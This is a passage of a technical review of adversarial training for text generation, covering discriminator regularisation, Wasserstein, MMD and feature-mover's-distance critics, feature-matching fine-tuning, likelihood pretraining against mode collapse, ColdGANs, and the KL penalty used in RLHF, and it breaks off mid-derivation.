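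InitialGAN beat likelihood training on backward BLEU by about 0.01 on each dataset, but repeated itself somewhat more. The comparison did not include a temperature sweep because InitialGAN has no word probabilities to adjust. The likelihood-trained model's news sentences were more varied than real ones, so a lower temperature might have closed the BLEU gap. Ren and Li acknowledge that training is slow because the generator writes sentences word by word, which limits InitialGAN's use on large datasets.

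### Too strong or too uninformed

A different explanation is that discriminators learned too little about language. Yu and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that the reward is meaningful only if the discriminator can consistently distinguish real from unnatural data. Their results with different update schedules support it, since the discriminator with too little training gave the generator misleading feedback. Cai and colleagues' CNN also supports it, because it missed most of the evidence that an ideal classifier would have used.

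A discriminator can be too strong even when it has learned little that generalizes. On the small Penn Treebank dataset, ScratchGAN's discriminator quickly overfitted to the training data. An overfitted discriminator can classify its training sentences very confidently but rank new ones poorly. Weakening it would make its scores less extreme but would not improve its ranking of new sentences.

More elaborate discriminators did not clearly help. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried bidirectional discriminators, which judge each word using the words after it as well as those before it, but these tended to overfit and gave less useful feedback. Using several discriminators with different architectures worked no better than using one. Semeniuta and colleagues tested LeakGAN's idea of passing the discriminator's internal features to the generator. Compared with the same system without those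 features, the Fréchet distance improved from 0.385 to 0.352, but the reverse language-model score worsened from 87.4 to 99.5. If the features had contained much useful knowledge of language, the benefit would probably have been clearer.

ScratchGAN's dependence on GloVe vectors suggests that knowledge from a larger text collection helps. But the generator and discriminator both used these vectors, so the experiment cannot show which network depended on them. A cleaner test would pretrain only the discriminator and leave the generator's design unchanged.

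### Smoothing or handicapping

Regularisation can make the score change more gradually between similar sentences without making the discriminator less accurate on new text. By preventing memorisation, it may even make it more accurate. Too few updates or too small a network also produce milder scores, but only because the discriminator has learned less. The experiments with ScratchGAN and InitialGAN mostly favour smoothing, though not every form of it worked:

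| Change | ScratchGAN | InitialGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Helped, together with dropout and weight decay | Helped, in both networks |
| Discriminator dropout | Helped, as part of the same group | No improvement |
| Weight decay | Helped, as part of the same group | Used, but not tested separately |
| Spectral normalisation | Not reported | Unsuccessful |
| Noise in every layer of both networks | Not reported | Unsuccessful |
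| Simple discriminator first, complex one later | Unsuccessful | Not reported |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | Unsuccessful | Not reported |
| Training against past versions | No gain | Not reported |

ScratchGAN's ablation added its three forms of regularisation (layer normalisation, dropout and weight decay) together. Runs without weight decay also gave good results, so layer normalisation or dropout probably helped more. InitialGAN already penalised the slope of its discriminator, which may have made dropout redundant.

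There is less evidence against handicapping the discriminator, but it is fairly consistent. SeqGAN became unstable when its discriminator trained too little, and ScratchGAN did not benefit from starting with a simple discriminator. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspect that a discriminator introduced later is poorly matched to a generator that trained without it. InitialGAN's discriminator had 1,024 features per layer, twice as many as its generator had. Still, the failure with five discriminator updates suggests that extra training can hurt even a regularised discriminator.

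De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also found that the discriminator's raw probabilities were a poor guide to whether training was going well. The discriminator could provide a good signal even when its outputs were far from 1 and 0, as long as it scored real and generated text differently. One would expect this if useful rewards depend on a smooth, informative score. But no experiment compared a smoothed discriminator with a weakened one of equal accuracy, and ScratchGAN's largest gain came from bigger batches, which neither smooth nor weaken the discriminator.

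## Wasserstein, feature-matching and optimal-transport critics

Regularisation makes a discriminator's probability change more gradually, but an ideal discriminator still scores any sentence that real writers almost never produce near zero. It can score a sentence with one wrong word about as low as a string of random words. A critic that measures distance can score the two differently, because a sentence with one wrong word is still close to real text.

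### Two separated points

Suppose every real example is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. A perfect discriminator exists whenever $\theta$ is not 0, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance the generator's probability must move to match the real distribution. Here it is $|\theta|$.

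| Generator's output $\theta$ | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 4 to 1 brings the generator much closer to the real data, but only the Wasserstein distance falls.

Sampled text is a milder case because the perfect-discrimination theorems don't apply to it. But the total variation distances of Cai and colleagues' ten generators imply Jensen–Shannon divergences between 0.55 and 0.69, so even large improvements in a generator would change this divergence only slightly.

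### The Wasserstein critic

Nobody can compute the cheapest way of moving probability between all real and all generated sentences. A Wasserstein GAN instead trains a critic $f$, using the identity

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)]$$

where $f$ may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1 (a 1-Lipschitz function). Without this limit, the critic could double the gap just by doubling its scores. With $\theta = 4$, the best critic falls steadily by 1 per unit between 0 and 4, so the generator finds the same slope wherever it is.

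The original Wasserstein GAN limited the slope by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions, and that their gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer unless the clipping range was carefully tuned. They added a gradient penalty to the critic's loss instead:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = 10$$

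Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the line between a real example and a generated one. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 because an optimal critic has that slope along the lines joining generated examples to their real counterparts.

The gradient penalty made image GANs much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images, using both the penalised Wasserstein loss and the standard GAN loss. Of these, 147 reached an Inception score (a measure of image quality) of 5 only with the penalised Wasserstein loss, 42 reached it with both losses, and none reached it only with the standard one. But the critic can still memorise its training data. On 1,000 handwritten digits, it overfitted faster than the generator, and its estimate of the Wasserstein distance became inaccurate.

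### Distances between sentences

The critic's slope is defined only over a continuous space of inputs. A photograph can be made slightly brighter, but no text lies between "dog" and "cat". Wasserstein text generators therefore output soft vectors, while real text is still encoded as one-hot vectors.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and real text is "dog" half the time and "cat" half the time.

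| Generator's output | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" or "cat" equally often, as slightly soft vectors such as (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Always "dog", as a one-hot vector | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Always the blend (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The Wasserstein distance has a real advantage in that slight softness in a generator's outputs adds almost nothing to it, while an ordinary discriminator can use that softness to separate them perfectly from real text. However, the distance does not distinguish a generator that has collapsed onto "dog" from one whose output isn't a word at all. With 100 equally common words, an equal blend of them all would actually be closer to real text than any single word, at 0.99 against 1.40. A critic can therefore use much of its limited slope to tell soft vectors from hard ones, especially early in training, when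 the outputs are softest.

One-hot vectors also represent meaning badly, since "dog" is as far from "cat" as from "the". *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2017) points out that "a boy is swimming" and "boy is swimming" are far apart when compared word by word. All four positions differ, counting the blank at the end, so the Euclidean distance is 2.83. Replacing "swimming" with "the" gives a distance of only 1.41. A limit on the critic's slope therefore allows a larger score gap between the two sensible sentences than between the original and the nonsensical "a boy is the".

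### Wasserstein text models in practice

Gulrajani and colleagues tested their critic on text with a convolutional generator that turns random numbers into 32 characters at once. One sample begins "In the bankaway of smarling the". They attributed the frequent spelling errors to the generator choosing each character independently. They could not get comparable results with the standard GAN loss, though they did not claim that this was impossible. They were also unsure whether the method would work beyond a toy language model.

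Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, kept the penalised loss but made both networks recurrent, so that each character depends on all the earlier ones. To keep the generator differentiable, they fed it a weighted average of character vectors at each step instead of a chosen character. This produced nonsense until they added three aids:

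- **Curriculum learning** starts with sequences of one character and slowly lengthens them to 32.
- **Variable length** puts sequences of every length up to the current maximum into each batch.
- **Teacher helping** gives the generator the start of a real sentence and asks it for only the next character.

The table shows the percentage of generated words and word sequences that also occur in a held-out test set.

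| Generator | Single words | Word pairs | Three words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 64.4 | 25.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Recurrent, no aids | 28.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, variable length only | 80.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, curriculum and variable length | 68.1 | 24.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Recurrent, all three aids | 87.7 | 54.1 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

The single-word column is misleading. With variable length alone, the generator wrote mostly isolated letters, which probably count as words because they also occur in the test set. Results for longer sequences clearly improve with all three aids, although this measure, like BLEU, does not account for variety. Much of the gain came from teacher helping, which trains the generator on real prefixes, as likelihood training does. Press and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back exposure bias.

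They also got better results with five generator updates per critic update, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues default to five critic updates per generator update. In theory, a Wasserstein critic should become more useful as it approaches its optimum, so the result suggests that something other than an undertrained critic was limiting the generator.

Papers disagree on whether the gradient still vanishes with a Wasserstein critic. *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* reports that Wasserstein critics give a text generator better gradients because they rarely saturate. In *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2018) claim that on text the gradient vanishes after a few iterations, even with clipping or a gradient penalty, and cite earlier work on cracking ciphers with GANs.

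Both could be right, because the gradient must also pass through the generator's softmax. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A critic with a slope of 1 can therefore pass almost no gradient to a generator whose softmax probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. Press and colleagues observed that their generator quickly learned to put nearly all the probability on a few characters.

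Semeniuta and colleagues compared GANs with a language model and found no GAN convincingly better. Two of the GANs used the penalised Wasserstein loss, one with a convolutional generator and the other with a recurrent generator that receives its own soft output at the next step.

### TextGAN and maximum mean discrepancy

TextGAN, the system of Zhang and colleagues, compares sentences by learned features instead of individual words. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on a kernel $k$ that measures how similar two feature vectors are:

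$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real sentences, and $y$ and $y'$ are the features of two generated ones. The term $\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$ grows when generated sentences resemble each other, so a batch of near-copies increases the loss even before the discriminator is retrained.

The formula also equals the squared distance between the average real and average generated vectors in a larger feature space that the kernel defines. Matching averages penalises missing variety because every kind of sentence contributes to the average. If 30% of real captions mention an animal, a generator that writes only about animals averages 100% on that feature, however good each caption is.

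A single average can still miss a collapse. Suppose one feature equals −1 for half of the real sentences and +1 for the rest. A generator whose sentences all have the value 0 matches the average exactly. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$ compares averages, spreads and all higher moments, but the weight it gives them depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | MMD² if all sentences are 0 | MMD² if all are +1 | MMD² if half are −1, half +1 |
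|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the narrow kernel, a generator at 0 could move to 0.2 without noticeably changing the MMD, so its gradient vanishes as it does with a saturated discriminator. The wide kernel compares little more than the averages and hardly penalises the generator at 0. Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of kernels with five bandwidths close to the typical distance between the feature vectors of real sentences.

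TextGAN's discriminator is a convolutional network that turns each sentence into 900 features. It learns to classify sentences as real or generated, to recover the random code used to generate a sentence, and to find features that increase the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between real and generated text. The generator is trained only to reduce the MMD. Before adversarial training, the discriminator is pretrained on real sentences with two words swapped, which forces it to learn something about word order.

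Zhang and colleagues trained TextGAN on a mixture of sentences from books and scientific abstracts. It reached a BLEU-4 of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for SeqGAN and 0.02 for a variational autoencoder. Matching only the average features gave 0.09, so the higher moments may have helped, but each score had a margin of about 0.04 or 0.05. They did not include an ordinary language model in the comparison, and neither BLEU nor their other metric, a density estimate over sentence vectors, counts repeated sentences.

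Later measurements of TextGAN's variety conflict. On news text, Lu and colleagues found almost total collapse, but Chen and colleagues, four of whom had worked on TextGAN, reported a Self-BLEU of only 0.29 for sequences of up to four words. Different sample sizes or variation between runs could explain part of the disagreement.

### Why matched features can hide poor text

Matching 900 averages imposes 900 conditions on the generator, but the number of possible sentences is far larger. Many different distributions over sentences therefore satisfy them all, and some of these produce bad text. If the features recorded only which words occur, a generator could match every average with scrambled sentences. Each of TextGAN's filters covers three to five words at a time and keeps only its strongest response, so a sentence made of plausible short phrases can have realistic features even if the phrases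 don't fit together.

The published samples fit this explanation. One begins "i wanted in alone in a gene expression dataset", which joins the styles of the two sources without making sense. Zhang and colleagues note that meaning suffers most in sentences longer than 20 words.

Zhang and colleagues had argued that a discriminator is unlikely to tell real from generated text if their features have similar distributions. In their experiment, the averages of the 900 features matched well and the covariances matched in general, yet the discriminator gave generated sentences only about a 5% probability of being real. Small mismatches spread over many features can add up to strong evidence, and a batch of 256 sentences may be too small for the generator's training to detect them. Zhang and colleagues say that a reliable comparison needs a batch size proportional to the number of features. They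 suspect instead that the generator was stuck at a point where any small change would have increased its loss.

### FM-GAN

Chen and colleagues criticised TextGAN for its sensitivity to the bandwidth, its computational cost and its tendency to write short sentences. Their system, FM-GAN, matches individual real sentences with individual generated ones. For $n$ real feature vectors $f_i$ and $n$ generated ones $f'_j$, the feature-mover's distance is

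$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\left(1 - \cos(f_i, f'_j)\right), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the share of probability that moves between real sentence $i$ and generated sentence $j$. The constraints require the plan to use every real and every generated sentence equally.

As a small example, let the features be directions on a sheet of paper. The two real sentences point to 0° and 90°, and the generated ones to 20° and 70°. The costs are:

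| | Generated, 20° | Generated, 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 0° | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Real, 90° | 0.66 | 0.06 |

The optimal plan matches 0° with 20° and 90° with 70°, for an average distance of 0.06. If the generator wrote two perfect copies of the real sentence at 0°, one copy would match it exactly, but the other would have to match the sentence at 90°, a distance of 1. The average would be 0.5, so two flawed but different sentences score much better than two perfect copies. A score that compared each generated sentence only with its nearest real one would rate the copies as perfect.

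FM-GAN trains its generator to reduce the feature-mover's distance between real and generated sentences, and trains a convolutional feature extractor to increase it. The distance uses cosine costs, which cannot exceed 2, so the extractor can't inflate it by scaling up its features, and FM-GAN needs no separate limit on the slope. The distance can still saturate in principle, because if the extractor pointed all real sentences in one direction and all generated ones in the opposite direction, every cost would be 2 and the slope of the cosine would be zero.

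Small batches can also favour a generator that writes compromises over one that matches the real data. Suppose the features of real sentences point to 0° or 90° equally often, and each batch contains one real and one generated sentence. A perfect generator would have an average cost of 0.5, because the two sentences differ half the time. A generator that always writes a compromise at 45° would have a cost of only 0.29. In this example, the perfect generator does better once batches contain at least four real and four generated sentences. Real text has far more kinds of sentence than a batch can hold, so some bias towards bland compromises may remain unless the extractor learns to separate them from real text.

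The table shows some of the results Chen and colleagues reported. Ten judges rated 100 news sentences from each source on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Source | Captions: BLEU-4 | Captions: Self-BLEU-4 | News: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.389 | 0.232 | 2.54 |
| SeqGAN | 0.361 | 0.278 | 2.55 |
| TextGAN | 0.484 | 0.217 | 3.03 |
| LeakGAN | 0.602 | 0.689 | 3.41 |
| FM-GAN | 0.618 | 0.325 | 3.72 |
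| Real sentences | – | – | 4.21 |

FM-GAN matched LeakGAN's quality on captions with far less repetition. Its news sentences are often fluent but vague. For example, one begins "It was a great thing for us to be in the case". Judges who see one sentence at a time may not mind the vagueness.

FM-GAN always picks the most probable word and gets its variety from a random input vector, which should make its wording safer than that of a likelihood-trained model sampled at full temperature. Caccia and colleagues made a fairer comparison by including FM-GAN in their temperature sweep, using the best model its developers could supply. Likelihood training did better, reversing FM-GAN's original advantage, although the sweep may suit FM-GAN less well than other systems because temperature is not its normal source of variety.

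### Feature matching for fine-tuning language models

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) returned to feature matching in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, using a pretrained language model as the generator. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), has no discriminator. A frozen copy of the original model computes a feature vector $\phi$ for each prompt and its completion from the activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of real and generated completions for each prompt.

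The model writes $n$ completions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n$ of a prompt that has a real completion $y$. In the basic version, completion $j$ earns the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne j} \phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(\hat{y}_i)$$

and the model is updated by policy gradient. Because the completions consist of sampled tokens, the feature network never sees soft vectors. The first term rewards similarity to the real completion, while the second penalises similarity to the model's other completions.

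Suppose real completions of a prompt are of type A or type B equally often, and the two types have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. If the model writes A with probability $p$, the average reward is $1 - 2p$ for A and $2p - 1$ for B. At $p = 0.9$, A earns −0.8 and B earns +0.8, so the model shifts towards B until both are equally common. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding whichever type it scored higher. However, if the model never writes B, the policy gradient cannot restore it.

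Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning (likelihood training on the same examples) and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing their tests. These are their best results for each method on programming questions, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The last column is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Training | Negative log-likelihood of held-out text | Feature-matching loss | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, 16 attempts |
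|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on tests | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

EBFT was about as accurate as reinforcement learning with test-based rewards. It ran no tests, but it did have access to the reference solutions. It also predicted held-out solutions better than supervised fine-tuning, which is trained to do that. Most versions of EBFT add some ordinary likelihood training, but the version without it still reached about 0.25. Reinforcement learning with test-based rewards made real solutions much less probable under the model, which is consistent with the model narrowing its output, although general drift could have the same effect.

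EBFT's advantage was smaller in translation. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, EBFT scored 0.725, supervised fine-tuning 0.717 and reinforcement learning 0.697. The difference between EBFT and supervised fine-tuning disappeared when only the best of 16 translations was scored.

The choice of feature network had only a modest effect. A network with random weights was modestly worse, and one with 7 billion parameters was no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Removing whitening, which stops a few dominant directions from controlling the loss, did much more damage. The gains may therefore depend less on what the feature network has learned about code than on training the model on its own completions with a well-scaled distance.

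A frozen feature network cannot adapt if the model learns to match its features with bad completions. Jelassi and colleagues prove that matching the average features recovers the real distribution if the features are rich enough, but they only hypothesize that their own features come close to this. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters that could already write, using completions of just 8 tokens. The improvement in feature matching carried over to longer completions, but the experiments do not show whether it would last through much longer training against the same fixed features.

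## Likelihood training as a protection against collapse

Most language GANs trained by policy gradient start with a generator pretrained on real text by maximum likelihood, and some return to likelihood training between adversarial updates. Reinforcement learning for large language models similarly uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Both methods limit how much the reward can change the model, but they protect against different failures.

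### What pretraining supplies

A policy gradient can only reinforce sentences that the generator already writes. Suppose 100 of the 5,700 words in the vocabulary are acceptable at each position. An untrained generator that picks words uniformly would complete an acceptable 20-word sentence about once in $10^{35}$ attempts. Nearly everything it wrote would be gibberish with nearly the same reward. After likelihood training, some of its sentences are clearly better than others, so their rewards can differ.

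Pretraining also teaches the generator to give some probability to almost every kind of sentence in its training data, because maximum likelihood heavily penalises omissions. Adversarial training starts with this variety but has no reliable way to restore what it loses. Caccia and colleagues inferred the generator's sharp drop in entropy from a jump in the negative log-likelihood of held-out text, which means that the first adversarial updates made real sentences less probable under the generator.

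### How much the GANs depended on it

Semeniuta and colleagues report that, without pretraining, most GANs that sample words barely did better than random output. Their main comparison included six word-sampling GANs, all pretrained, and two Wasserstein GANs with soft outputs and no pretraining.

| Generator | Fréchet distance | Reverse language-model score | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
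| Language model | 0.27 | 80 | 3.37 |
| Six pretrained GANs | 0.32–0.40 | 81–114 | 2.47–3.49 |
| Soft outputs, recurrent | 1.46 | 2,273 | 1.40 |
| Soft outputs, convolutional | 1.81 | 4,000 | 1.88 |

Lower is better in the first two numeric columns. The gap is very large, but the unpretrained systems also used a different loss and a different kind of output, so pretraining may not explain all of it. ScratchGAN, a later language GAN, worked without likelihood pretraining.

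De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that developers of existing language GANs also limited the number of adversarial epochs and often used small learning rates. The two large hyperparameter searches described earlier also favoured low rates, and Semeniuta and colleagues suggest that low rates keep the generator's weights close to those of the original language model. If so, most of the best GANs' quality may come from pretraining.

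A small learning rate protects against collapse by slowing harmful changes to the generator, but it slows useful ones too. Caccia and colleagues doubted that adversarial training made many useful changes. It lowers entropy, which makes individual samples look better and can give the impression that the generator has learned something. They left open whether adversarial training changes what the generator has learned or is just an inefficient way to reduce entropy.

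### Returning to real text during training

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) adds likelihood updates to the adversarial loop. The generator first writes a reply to a prompt and learns from the discriminator's score. It then trains on the human reply to the same prompt, with the reward fixed at 1. This second update is ordinary likelihood training, or teacher forcing. When the generator's replies all score badly, the discriminator gives it no example of a good reply, but the human reply does. The paper describes the likelihood update as a regulariser that acts when the generator starts to drift from the training data.

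The fixed reward of 1 for human replies also protects against a dominant discriminator if the other rewards are raw discriminator scores. When the best generated reply scores 0.004, the human reply has 250 times its weight, so the combined procedure is close to pure likelihood training, assuming equal learning rates. Rescaling the rewards removes this protection because the adversarial updates keep their usual size even when the discriminator ranks replies poorly.

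*End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (2017) interleaves adversarial and likelihood training to prevent forgetting. Its generator learns to give human-like answers to machine-generated lines of dialogue, while likelihood updates on human dialogue preserve its answers to human lines. Guan and colleagues interleaved the two kinds of training to reduce mode collapse.

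LeakGAN also interleaves likelihood training with adversarial training. During likelihood training, its worker learns to predict the next word in real text, and its manager learns to set goals that match the changes in features along real sentences. LeakGAN still became repetitive. On COCO captions, it had the same BLEU-5 score as the likelihood-trained model of Caccia and colleagues, 0.21, but a Self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.38.

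No experiment isolates how much interleaving helped LeakGAN. Semeniuta and colleagues left it out of their simplified versions, but those versions also differed from the original in other ways. Caccia and colleagues alternated likelihood and adversarial updates in some of their GAN configurations, but these do not isolate the effect either.

The full version of MaliGAN combines likelihood and adversarial training within a sentence. The generator receives the beginning of a real sentence and completes it. The real words contribute an ordinary likelihood gradient, and the discriminator's odds determine the weight of the generated words. The real part covers the whole sentence at first and then shrinks, so training begins as pure likelihood training and gradually depends more on the discriminator.

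The discriminator trains on the same partly real sentences, which probably makes its task harder at first, because a sentence with 15 real words out of 20 contains far fewer clues than one written entirely by the generator. Che and colleagues introduced the real prefixes to reduce the variance of the gradient on long sequences. The protection against collapse fades as the prefixes shrink and ends once the generator writes whole sentences. The full version's slightly lower perplexity is weak evidence that the prefixes help, because that version included other changes as well.

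### Sampling only likely text

The ColdGANs of Scialom and colleagues start from a likelihood-trained generator and then restrict the text it explores. Scialom and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary sampling has a more than 99.96% chance of picking at least one word from the unreliable tail of the distribution within 20 steps. One such word can spoil a sentence and make its reward uninformative. ColdGANs therefore sample at a low temperature, which keeps the sentences close to the generator's most probable ones.

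Simply training the low-temperature generator would achieve little, because the network could adjust by rescaling its outputs. ColdGANs instead update the original generator and correct for the unusual sampling with importance weights. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the generator at temperature 1 and $p_{\text{cold}}$ is the sampling distribution, each sentence gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{p_{\text{cold}}(x)}$$

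Suppose the generator assigns two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.988 and 0.012, so the likely word has a weight of 0.91 and the unlikely one a weight of 8.2. Each sample of the unlikely word therefore counts for more, though it is drawn less often. ColdGANs cap the weight at 5 to avoid very large updates, and make up the difference with an extra sample from the original generator.

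One variant uses nucleus sampling, which excludes the tail entirely. Importance weights cannot correct for sentences with zero sampling probability, so this variant mixes in temperature sampling. In all versions, the reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies the text as human and 0 otherwise.

The table shows BLEU-4 scores with the 60-million-parameter T5 model.

| Training | Question generation | Summarisation |
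|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| Ordinary GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 |
| 10% nucleus, 90% temperature 1 | 18.97 | 14.04 |
| 90% nucleus, 10% temperature 1 | 20.85 | 16.21 |
| 90% nucleus, 10% temperature 0.2 | 20.55 | 16.86 |

The ordinary GAN made the pretrained model worse, while most of the cautious versions improved it. The most informative comparison is between the two mixtures with temperature 1, which differ only in their share of nucleus sampling. The version in the last row gave stable results, with a standard deviation below 0.09 over ten runs. Removing its replay of older samples hardly changed the scores.

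These two tasks provide little evidence about mode collapse because their metrics score only one output per input. On news sentences generated without a prompt, ColdGANs did better than likelihood training on BLEU and Self-BLEU across a whole temperature sweep, while the ordinary GAN did worse. This result is promising but not conclusive, because those metrics don't detect incoherence or missing topics.

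Three people also rated questions generated by BART, a larger pretrained model. Adversarial training raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.66 for human questions. Answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01. Scialom and colleagues suggest that human questions scored lower on fluency because people write less formally and make more grammatical mistakes. The gap could equally mean that the generator has moved towards safe, polished wording.

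The importance weights keep the average gradient the same as in an ordinary GAN with the same discriminator. ColdGANs therefore do not penalise the generator for moving away from the likelihood solution. Their advantage must come from less noisy updates and from a discriminator trained on the likely sentences that ordinary discriminators often misclassify.

### Whether likelihood training already does the job

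Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, give a theoretical reason why adversarial training might add so little. Let $f(x)$ be a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a text is generated. Its advantage is

$$\alpha(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]$$

A classifier that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Many GANs, including those with Wasserstein and MMD critics, are trained to minimise the largest advantage any allowed classifier can achieve.

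The goal of producing samples that are hard to distinguish from real data can conflict with likelihood when the generator is too simple. Suppose a model of people's ages must give equal probability to every age from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person, because a lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability and make the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. The model then assigns about 17% probability to ages of 100 or more, which is easy to recognise as false. A lower maximum would produce samples that are harder to distinguish from real data.

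The conflict disappears for log-linear models, which have the form $p_\theta(x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f(x)}$ for a fixed list of features $f_i$. Their forward KL divergence from real text satisfies

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[f_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f_i(x)] = \alpha(f_i)$$

At the likelihood solution every derivative is zero, so none of the features can distinguish generated from real text. A GAN whose discriminator used the same features would reach the same solution if it converged. For a model that represents only word frequencies, likelihood training amounts to counting words. Adversarial training would instead generate text, detect that a word such as "the" is too rare, raise its probability and repeat.

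Alvarez-Melis and colleagues extend the argument beyond fixed features. If a classifier has an advantage of at least $a$ against the training texts, the reweighted generator

$$p'(x) \propto p_{\text{gen}}(x)\, e^{-a f(x)}$$

has a negative log-likelihood on those texts that is lower by at least $a^2/2$. For a classifier with 60% accuracy, the guaranteed gain is 0.02 per text. Conversely, if another model has a better likelihood than the generator, the ratio of their probabilities provides a classifier, as long as that ratio stays within fixed limits.

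Reweighting whole texts is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible texts, so the efficient version of the argument uses a classifier for single tokens. Its input is the start of a real text followed by either the real next token or a generated one. If the classifier has an average advantage of $b$ over $N$ positions, reweighting the next-token probabilities lowers the negative log-likelihood by at least $Nb^2/2$.

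This process cannot be repeated forever, because the negative log-likelihood cannot fall below zero. A generator with a training perplexity of 42 starts at about 3.74 per token. If every classifier has an advantage of at least 0.1, each round removes at least 0.005 per token, so at most about 750 rounds are possible. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also applied one such reweighting to a trained SeqGAN generator, and its likelihood improved by at least the predicted amount.

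The theory's exact equivalence covers only a neural language model's log-linear last layer, because the features that layer receives change during training. The general result requires generators and classifiers of similar power, and a reweighted generator may be a larger network than the original. A better likelihood on the training texts can also reflect overfitting.

Single-token tests also miss exposure bias, since every prefix comes from real text. Scialom and colleagues' comparison of the two settings suggests that using real prefixes makes generated text look harder to detect than it is.

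De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial training may have another advantage, because a discriminator might generalise to good sentences missing from the training set, whereas likelihood training directly rewards only the sentences in it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do not claim that likelihood training is always better, and they acknowledge that a higher likelihood does not always mean better samples. Their argument is strongest for language models because these can easily compute the probability of each token. This is much harder for high-dimensional images, which may help explain why GANs were more useful there.

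### The KL penalty

Scialom and colleagues thought rewards based directly on human judgement worked very well but were not viable in practice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had trained language models this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a reward model in place of human judges. They also added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty became a standard part of RLHF.

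Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen reference model, usually the one from which training starts. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, so divide it by its sum $Z$ over all texts:

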